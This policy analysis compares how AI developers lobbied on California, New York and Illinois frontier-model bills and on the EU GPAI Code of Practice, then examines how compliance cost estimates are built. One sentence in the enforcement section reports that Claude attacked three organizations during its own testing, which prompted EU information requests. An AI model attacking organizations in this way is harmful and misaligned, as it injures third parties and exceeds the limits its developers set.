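Together, the bills suggest that developers opposed liability and the power to block releases more than paperwork. Anthropic's July 2024 letter is some of the best evidence, because in it the company sorted the clauses by importance. Anthropic had already applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies that can train such large models. It asked for major changes to pre-harm enforcement and the proposed agency, and listed the reporting deadline and the documentation of tests under "minor changes". Andreessen Horowitz also gave most space to legal exposure, though it complained that protocols, annual reviews and audits would be expensive for startups. The Markup noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their letters.

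Firms' positions also softened, as expected, when SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban, liability clause, shutdown requirement and audits. Anthropic moved from cautious support to endorsement, Google from criticism to silence, and Meta from criticism to mild praise. Both states had removed every power to stop a dangerous release by the time their laws were final, but every version kept the duty to publish a safety plan.

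Developers were divided over liability, with Anthropic asking for some and Meta opposing it. Anthropic's stated reason was that private companies lack adequate incentives to prevent catastrophes. It also had a commercial reason, since courts that judged developers by their safety protocols would probably be easier on Anthropic than on any rivals that spend less on safety. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both attacked the clause allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred, though they agreed on little else.

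A larger weakness is that SB 53 changed several things at once. It dropped the clauses above, cut the fines and lengthened the reporting deadline, so nobody can tell from two bills which change won over which company. Illinois offers a partial test. In July 2026 it enacted SB 315, which resembles the laws in California and New York but adds an annual outside audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

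*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Audits like those it requires are therefore unlikely to explain much of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the audits, arguing that the requirement was premature without certified auditors or agreed standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) answers that the audit is modest because it checks a company against its own promises, not a safety standard. This also makes the Illinois bill a limited test of why OpenAI opposed SB 1047. SB 1047's auditors would have measured compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care, and OpenAI might have opposed that while accepting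 the Illinois version.

No state has tried a law with only the liability or only the ban and recorded developers' views on it. The RAISE Act of 2025 came closest because it had the ban without the liability, but the companies it covered made their arguments mostly in private, so the comparison can't show which of the two they feared more.

### Other explanations

OpenAI's letter suggests that it objected mainly to who would regulate, but the company accepted state rules once they were milder and resembled each other. If it had objected to state regulation of frontier models as such, it should have opposed every state's bill, whatever the content. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks".

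The change could have come about because the rules had lost the clauses OpenAI feared, or because Congress had still not acted and three similar laws were less trouble than three different ones. These causes are hard to separate. A company that dislikes a bill's content may also find it more polite to say that the wrong government wrote it. OpenAI's 2024 letter is compatible with the company having a large stake in SB 1047 or almost none.

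Fear of precedent explains some of what the letters contain. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that regulation of technology usually starts when a product reaches consumers, and that SB 1047 would regulate developers directly for the first time. A company with this worry would fight a mild first law almost as hard as a strict one. The trade groups fought SB 53 this way and cited precedent. The 2026 campaign against Bores also fits this explanation, because Leading the Future spent its money after the ban had been removed and the penalties reduced. But precedent does not explain why Anthropic backed SB 53, the first law of its kind in the country, or why Google did not comment on it.

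Wiener suspected that some of the opposition was ideological, saying in 2024 that some in the technology industry opposed "any and all forms of AI regulation, no matter how limited or narrow". If so, we can learn nothing about a bill from their opposition to it. TechNet objected to SB 53 and to the Illinois audits, and the Chamber of Progress objected to SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. Neither pattern proves ideology, because a trade group may have many members with different worries and may object to anything that troubles one of them. Either way, objections from a group that opposes every bill are of little use for comparing bills. If Google and Meta left their complaints to trade groups, their friendlier public positions exaggerate how much their views had changed.

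Most of SB 1047's 165 registered opponents would not have had to comply with it. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 1047 had a different threshold, but even if it had covered 20 companies, about 145 of the opponents would have been outside it. The bill could still have hurt them indirectly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, so they would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing Llama. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organizations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, raised concerns on behalf of open-source developers, as did the AI Alliance (2024), a coalition that promotes open AI.

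Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't cover startups," but this objection was about how covered companies would respond. Such an indirect loss is a real cost of a rule, but it depends on a guess about how Meta would react, and some signatories may simply have believed the claim about jail. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which removed the complaint that it would cover startups directly.

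The count of company positions on SB 1047 looks very different without the companies that the bill would not have covered. Of the five companies that SB 53 now regulates, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Anthropic leaned in favor after the amendments, and the founder of xAI wanted it passed.

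## Lobbying on the EU Code of Practice and the decision to sign it

In the EU, developers could lobby over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice while experts were writing it, and then had to decide whether to sign it. Signing changes how regulators treat a company, so the Code provides evidence of what companies did as well as what they said. In California and New York, developers could only argue for or against a bill.

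### What the Code does

The EU AI Act requires GPAI providers to document their models and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also address systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, and the Code supplies it. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters expected 5 to 15 such providers at any time, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief co-written by an official at the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these duties.

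Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should reduce their paperwork and make enforcement more predictable. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) noted that the AI Office would also not act in the short term against signatories that fell short at first.

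Accounts differ on how much protection a signature gives. CSET (2025) described it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the Code also complies with the Act. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) that companies can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, but that this creates no such presumption. Freshfields is probably right, since the drafters wrote in March 2025 that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

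### From the second draft to the final text

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the writing of the Code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, along with workshops for model providers.

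The table follows four requirements that became weaker along the way.

| Requirement | Earlier draft | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: a systemic risk that providers must assess | Third draft: on a list of risks for "potential consideration" |
| Checking copyright in datasets obtained from others | Second draft: due diligence | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Final text: no such duty |
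| Protecting a model against theft | Third draft: security able to stop well-resourced attackers other than states | Final text: the provider sets its own security goal and justifies it |
| Publishing summaries of safety documents | Third draft: expected for every systemic-risk model | Final text: only where necessary, and not for models "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones |

The final text also has weaker whistleblower requirements. Prović notes that it only refers to an existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. The drafters had already dropped key performance indicators, the measurable targets attached to each commitment, from the third draft.

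Some duties became stricter. Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter replaced "reasonable efforts" with firm commitments in several places, such as a promise not to collect data from websites that courts or authorities recognize as persistent infringers. Providers must also respond to rightsholders' complaints within a reasonable time. In the safety chapter, they must keep records of serious incidents for five years instead of three. The drafters reduced the number of safety commitments from sixteen to ten mostly by merging them, so they cut less than the lower number implies.

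### What the campaign groups documented

In April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the lobbying written with the German campaign group LobbyControl. It draws on interviews with people involved in the process, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones.

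There is strong evidence that model providers had better access than other participants. They met the chairs in separate workshops, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. Some 350 other organizations took part in larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Kroet reported for Euronews, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage. That is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the chairs listed in the third draft. There was a practical reason for those workshops, though, because providers know best whether a test is feasible.

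The groups also raised concerns about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and insiders said the consultants mainly organized meetings and summarized comments. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

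The investigation found that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least worked from the same text. But the claim that they caused the change is an inference from the order of events. The drafters had 336 responses to the second draft and could have made the change for other reasons, and the investigation quotes no drafter explaining it.

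Another lobbying paper also matches the third draft. The unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to the second draft's performance indicators and asked for copyright due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft dropped the indicators and adopted the phrase, but "reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase, so this match is weaker than a shared sentence. The paper also opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, and the industry was still complaining about outside evaluations when the final text came out. The campaign groups concentrated on the requests that succeeded, but a fair test of influence would also count those that failed.

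Companies could also use their signatures to bargain. A civil society representative told the two groups that the Code would be "a joke" if the large providers stayed out, so the drafters had to give them enough to sign. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, by Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati (2025), made the same complaint. If they are right, a provider had a reason to sound reluctant whatever the Code would cost it. The companies' complaints from early 2025 are therefore poor evidence of cost, and the text they later signed was one the drafters had written partly to win their signatures.

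### What the industry objected to

The paper in the German register is mostly about compliance costs and the disclosure of secrets. It warns that reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work, and that publishing details of training data, computing power and energy use would help competitors and attackers. It also argues that the Code should not apply to companies' conduct outside Europe.

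The Computer & Communications Industry Association had opposed SB 53, and its European branch responded to the final Code on the day it appeared. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the safety measures clearer than before but still "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as its example. It said the copyright chapter had become worse, citing the complaint procedure, rules on search engines and a vague process for agreeing on new ways to opt out of data collection. It also claimed that signatories would be at a disadvantage to non-signatories. Google had helped to fund the association's campaign against California's news bills, yet it signed the Code three weeks after this statement. It either disagreed that signing was a disadvantage or accepted the disadvantage for other benefits.

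The largest public protest came on July 3, a week before the final text, when the heads of 46 companies asked the EU for a two-year pause on both the GPAI duties and the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes this letter and another from 33 startup founders and investors, who said that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk criticize the executives for protesting against something they had not read. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in drafting the Code and wanted it to succeed, but the timing supports the criticism. Participants in the drafting saw an overview of the final text only on the day of the executives' letter.

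Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, was among the 46. Mistral then signed the Code, within two weeks of the letter according to Prović. These acts are consistent because a company can want a rule delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply when the delay doesn't come. But using the letter to predict which companies would resist the Code would have given the wrong answer for Mistral.

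### What a signature reveals

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company can comply with the law by following the Code or by proving compliance another way, so signing shows which route it expects to be cheaper. A company would sign if following the Code cost $30 million a year and the alternative cost $40 million, but it would also sign if the figures were $3 million and $4 million. A long list of signatories therefore does not show whether the law is costly. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the alternative is expensive because a provider must show that its own methods work as well as the Code's.

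OpenAI fought SB 1047 in California but signed the EU Code, even though the Code is tied to a binding law and a regulator that can impose large fines. A company that opposed SB 1047 might have escaped the rule altogether, but OpenAI could not defeat the AI Act by refusing to sign the Code. Its signature is therefore not evidence that it had become more willing to accept regulation.

Companies' own explanations add a little. Before signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). He was describing a relationship with the regulator, which is valuable to a company that sells many other products in Europe. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work lines up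 with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Showing that it already complied was most useful at that point.

Anthropic's decision to sign is consistent with what it had asked for in California, because the safety chapter lets each company write its own framework and define which risks are acceptable. Google had doubted in early 2025 whether it would take part, and had complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. The text it eventually signed no longer listed discrimination as a mandatory risk. The Commission's list of signatories gives no reasons for signing, so for Amazon and IBM the general benefits of signing are as plausible an explanation as any other.

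The number of signatories is even weaker evidence of how costly the safety duties are. About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names plus xAI, and the large developers were all still on it. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so signing cost them little.

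Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence of cost than it appears, because Meta had taken its position months before the final text existed. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures far beyond the Act's scope. But Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, and they suspect American companies of using refusal to show support for the US government, which opposed the EU's digital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory reports instead that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Depending on the account, Meta's decision either had little to do with the final text or was a bargaining position that it kept after the text had changed.

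### Safety duties or copyright?

Much of the evidence suggests that the dispute over copyright was more bitter than the one over safety. A nonprofit representative who followed the drafting told the campaign groups that industry had resisted external evaluation and risk reduction, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The lobby group BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Companies had more at stake on copyright because a safety test adds to the cost of a model, while a strict copyright rule could make it unlawful to use data the model has already been trained on, and would strengthen the position of authors and publishers in court.

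xAI's choice is the clearest test, because it could accept or reject each chapter separately. It accepted the safety duties and left the other two chapters alone. This is also consistent with an objection to the transparency chapter, and xAI still has to meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties by other means. But it is hard to see why a company that thought the safety chapter was the costly part would sign only that one.

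Meta had the same option and did not take it, so copyright alone cannot explain its refusal. It was willing to make some safety commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Meta signed a White House plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, together with xAI, Google, OpenAI and others. A company risks much less by breaking a "morally binding" promise than by breaking one that a regulator enforces. Meta may have objected to the legal force behind the Code's safety duties, to particular measures, or to European supervision as such.

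The fight over the Code is weak evidence of how costly AI safety rules are, because the companies opposed a package that also covered transparency and copyright. xAI is the only large company that treated the parts separately, signing the safety and security chapter but not the other two.

### How much of the Code companies already followed

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), published by an AI governance institute at Oxford, compares the third draft of the code with companies' existing practices. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, the researchers looked for relevant passages in companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and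 found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the measures.

This kind of overlap reduces the cost a rule adds, because fewer companies have to change. If a measure costs each of twelve companies $1 million a year and five already do it, the rule adds $7 million a year. An estimate that ignores existing practice would put the added cost at $12 million.

CSET seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It wrote that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", citing assessments in which companies had almost never defined an acceptable level of risk and fewer than half reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities. The two findings are more compatible than they seem, partly because five companies out of more than a dozen is also fewer than half. Stelling and colleagues also looked for any relevant passage, without judging whether a company's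 practice would satisfy the Code. If a company wrote that it "considers" outside testing, they would have a quote for a measure requiring such testing, but the company might still face most of the cost of complying.

Caroli and Uuk add that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely corresponds to best practice. Since best practice is what the most careful companies already do, the safety chapter probably adds a small burden for a few developers and a considerable one for the rest. This helps explain why observers could disagree about how demanding the text is.

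The final text also moved closer to the baseline after the Oxford team made its comparison. A company whose security could not have met the third draft's standard can now choose a lower goal if it can justify that choice. As with SB 53, the rules could still stop companies from cutting back later, but only if the Commission enforces them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so companies that signed the Code in 2025 risked no penalty before then for failing to do what they had promised. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

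Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

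The first serious test involves two signatories: OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, which disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during its own testing. The Commission asked both for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

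The same OpenAI episode fell below California's reporting threshold because nobody was hurt. The Code, as Paul, Weiss summarize it, requires a report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so the European rules are stricter here as written. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The Code's signatories also committed to managing systemic risks while a model is still in development. It is unclear whether the Commission can hold a company to a commitment that goes further than the law, and Paul, Weiss note that the Code is not supposed to create new obligations. If the Commission cannot enforce such commitments, signing will have bound OpenAI and Anthropic to less than the Code's text implies.

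Three European policy groups also doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Their open letter, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The GPAI duties stayed on schedule. The 46 executives had asked for a pause on both sets of rules but got a delay only on the high-risk rules, which affect far more businesses. This could mean that a broad group of European companies can persuade the EU more easily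 than a few large developers, most of them American. It could also mean that the GPAI duties were harder to postpone because they had already taken effect. The letter doesn't help in choosing between these explanations, because its single request covered both sets of rules, and an executive who cared only about high-risk systems would have signed it too.

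## How compliance cost estimates for AI rules are made

Letters and signatures show that a company dislikes a rule, but they rarely put a price on it. Ex ante estimates, the cost forecasts that officials, consultants and researchers make before a rule takes effect, do. Most of those for AI rules use the same arithmetic:

cost = number of firms × (hours per firm × hourly wage + outside fees)

An estimate should count only the hours of work a rule adds, so the estimator has to guess both what the rule requires and what firms already do. Modest changes in each input can together make the estimate several times larger.

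### A worked example from California

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) commissioned a cost estimate for its rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making (software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan). The rules apply mostly to ordinary businesses rather than frontier developers, but the estimate is unusually detailed. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the first-year direct cost at $3.5 billion, most of it for labor.

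Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, retraced the calculation for the risk assessment. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year. They used a wage of $56.40 an hour, the plain average of $25.91 for an office worker, $42.67 for a compliance officer and $100.61 for a lawyer. That comes to $6,768 per business. The privacy act covers 52,326 businesses, so the total would be $354 million if all of them had to assess their risks. CPPA (2024) gave this figure as an upper bound.

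The economists did not know how many businesses the duty would apply to, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter of businesses ($89 million), half ($177 million) and all of them, and averaged the three to get $207 million. Rinehart objects that the headline figure for a rule meant for every business should be the cost of every business complying. That objection is weak here because the duty applies only to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk.

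Rinehart's point about wages is better. Many small businesses have no compliance staff and would have to hire a consultant, at about $148 an hour for a cybersecurity specialist. At that rate, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760 per business, or $929 million if all of them had to comply. Estimates based on 120 hours can therefore range from $89 million to $929 million.

Rinehart's ten-year totals seem to contain an error. He calculates a ten-year cost of $4 billion to $7 billion from the official risk assessment figures. But those figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to between $486 million and $765 million even before discounting. His ten-year range for the automated decision rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, is also about ten times what the official inputs imply.

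Outside fees matter more for the cybersecurity audits, which made up about $2 billion of the $3.5 billion. CPPA estimated that a business's first audit would cost between $40,000 and $363,000, depending on the hours, the auditor's rates and the baseline, in this case whether the business already follows a recognized security framework.

Critics said the method leaves too much out. CMC (2024), in comments on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, pointed out that the $3.5 billion covers only wages and payments to contractors, not the effects of customers or businesses changing their behavior in response to the rules. Behnke and colleagues estimated such effects separately by feeding the direct cost into a model of the state's economy. In the model, the state's output fell by $27 billion in the first year, almost eight times the direct cost, and gains followed in later years as cybercrime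 fell. A headline could give either $3.5 billion or $27 billion as the cost of the rules.

### How narrowing the rules halved the estimate

The California Department of Finance (2024) estimated that California's draft privacy rules on automated decisionmaking, cybersecurity and risk assessment would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed the draft. It expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs by $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, and the cost of the automated decision rules by 83 percent, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reported that the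 ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the duties on automated decision software now apply only when a business uses it for a significant decision about a consumer, and no longer to profiling for advertising or to training the software. A business now has 30 calendar days to hand over a risk assessment on request, up from 10 business days in the draft. CPPA repeatedly said it made changes to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

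Some of the first-year saving may be costs postponed to later years. The draft gave every business two years to complete its first audit, while the final rules set deadlines from April 2028 for the largest businesses to April 2030 for the smallest, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). That would help explain why the first-year estimate fell by more than the ten-year one.

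The total also fell largely because the rules now cover fewer businesses and fewer uses of software. A company that screens job applicants with software may face nearly the same work as before, so a halved total does not mean that the burden on each firm still covered has halved.

Even so, comparing two drafts is probably the best use of this method. If the economists guessed half the true number of hours, they did so for both drafts, so the error mostly cancels out of the ratio. Behnke and colleagues made such a comparison from the start and found that a looser package would cost 31 percent less than the original draft and a stricter one 83 percent more. Estimates by different authors may contain different errors, which would not cancel in this way.

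### The Future Society's estimate for frontier models

The most detailed estimate for frontier developers dates from 2023, when negotiators were still arguing over the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated that the duties the European Parliament wanted to place on general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model.

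The estimate for internal testing is based on a company needing five extra full-time staff for three months. Three would be operations or legal staff paid €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary found in Anthropic's job postings. The estimate for outside evaluation is based on evaluators working 10 days a month at $3,000 a day, with a second evaluation for models that fail. The assumed chance of failure ranges from 10 percent for the smallest models considered to 90 percent for the largest, with size measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

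| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Published share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

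The percentage falls because the investment grows about 33-fold between the two columns while the compliance cost less than doubles. The 0.07 percent figure is also for a hypothetical model, since no company had yet trained one with 10^26 operations.

The investment figures include the full price of the chips. The GPT-4 estimate of €457 million for the whole project is based on 25,000 chips at $12,500 each. A company can use the same chips for its next model, so charging all of them to one model makes compliance look cheaper relative to the investment. If the hardware served four models, the investment in GPT-4 would fall to about €147 million and compliance would rise from 0.22 to 0.7 percent of it, which is still small.

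The estimate uses a careful baseline, counting only testing beyond what companies already did. It is presented as an upper bound because the Parliament's text was the most burdensome proposal under discussion. But it omits the cost of publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in training data, which the same text required of developers. Copyright later became the part of the Code of Practice that the industry fought hardest. The estimate also predates the Code and its duties on security and incident reporting, so it is a poor guide to what signatories now spend.

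The Future Society used its result to recommend stricter rules, which gave it a reason to want a low number. But only a very large error would change the conclusion for the biggest models. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would be 0.7 percent of the investment at the top of the range and 13 percent at the bottom, which is enough to matter to a smaller developer.

### Asking language models

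Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected that official estimates were too low. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to a rule, and asked each how many hours the work would take.

Claude and Grok estimated that California's risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. The official estimate was 120. For a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed, the official estimate came to 333 hours per company, compared with 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart concluded that official projections "may be overly optimistic", especially about the years after the first, but conceded that all of the estimates were "heroic".

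This evidence is thin because Rinehart had no record of actual hours to compare the answers with. The models learned from overlapping text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had done the work. Rinehart took the idea from research in which language models imitated 1,052 real people after reading long interviews with them. His prompts contained no interviews with compliance officers, so the answers could not reflect what any company already does.

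In June 2025, Rinehart applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. The leading models' estimates of the time a frontier developer would spend on compliance ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law would be unpredictable, but it may just as well reflect the unpredictability of the models, whose estimates had also differed by a factor of four on the Commerce Department's much simpler rule.

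Rinehart gave his models a version of the bill that never became law. As he describes it, that version required regular outside audits and set fines of 5 to 15 percent of a model's computing cost, but both provisions were removed before the legislature passed the act. The amended act also has duties that his version lacked, such as registration and regular summaries of internal risks. Complying with the current law could therefore take more or fewer hours than he estimated.

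Bores sponsored the act, so he had as much reason to want a low estimate as Rinehart had to want a high one. He wrote that the act "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. If he was right, even 1,070 hours is too high, because the models' estimates probably included work that companies would do anyway.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers report to it every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. The reports would cover ownership, security and the results of safety tests. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. BIS did not convert the hours to dollars, but at California's rate for lawyers they would cost the whole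 industry about $503,000.

Three trade associations objected that this estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), the computer industry association that also opposed SB 53, divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and said that the resulting 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, said that, based on its members' experience, the work would take considerably more hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and listed the teams that would have to contribute to each report, from engineers who run the computing infrastructure to lawyers and staff who forecast customer demand.

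None of the three gave its own number. The Chamber had asked its members, so it could have offered at least a range. All three wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and a vague claim that the work would take longer was enough to support that request. A precise figure would have invited questions about how much of the time companies already spent on the same tests.

The figure of 333 hours per company also assumes that 15 companies would qualify, when BIS expected between zero and 15. If five had qualified, the same total would have allowed 1,000 hours each, which is close to Claude's estimate and might have drawn fewer complaints. Developers that had fully answered BIS's January 2024 survey would only have had to report changes.

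The only dollar figure Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, who told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At the California lawyer rate, that implies 17 to 24 times as many hours as BIS expected. Pundi X helps shops accept payment in cryptocurrency, so Wan may not be a reliable source on what frontier developers spend.

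Objections without figures seem to be common. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI. In comments of equal length, companies cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as companies, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many, so the three objections to the BIS estimate were sparse even for trade associations. However, the study counted citations, so payroll data that a company supplied without a reference would not have counted.

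Nobody is likely to learn whether the 5,000-hour estimate was right, because the proposal rested on President Biden's executive order on AI. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the order is no longer in force.

### The 17 percent figure

The best-known estimate of the cost of AI regulation is that the EU AI Act adds 17 percent. It comes from a study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published the study in April 2021. The legal news service DataGuidance reported the figure as a share of all AI investment in *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

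A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation used it to argue against the Act. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* describes the Center as a high-profile US lobbyist. In the Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

In reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10 percent of all AI systems. It also applied in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Center had probably multiplied 17 percent by the highest forecast of all AI investment in Europe. Counting only high-risk systems reduces its estimate from €31 billion to about €3 billion. If companies already met half of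 the requirements, that cost would halve.

The €400,000 figure had a similar origin. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thought that the Center had added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. A company that already had such a system would not pay the setup cost, and the cost would be lower for its second product.

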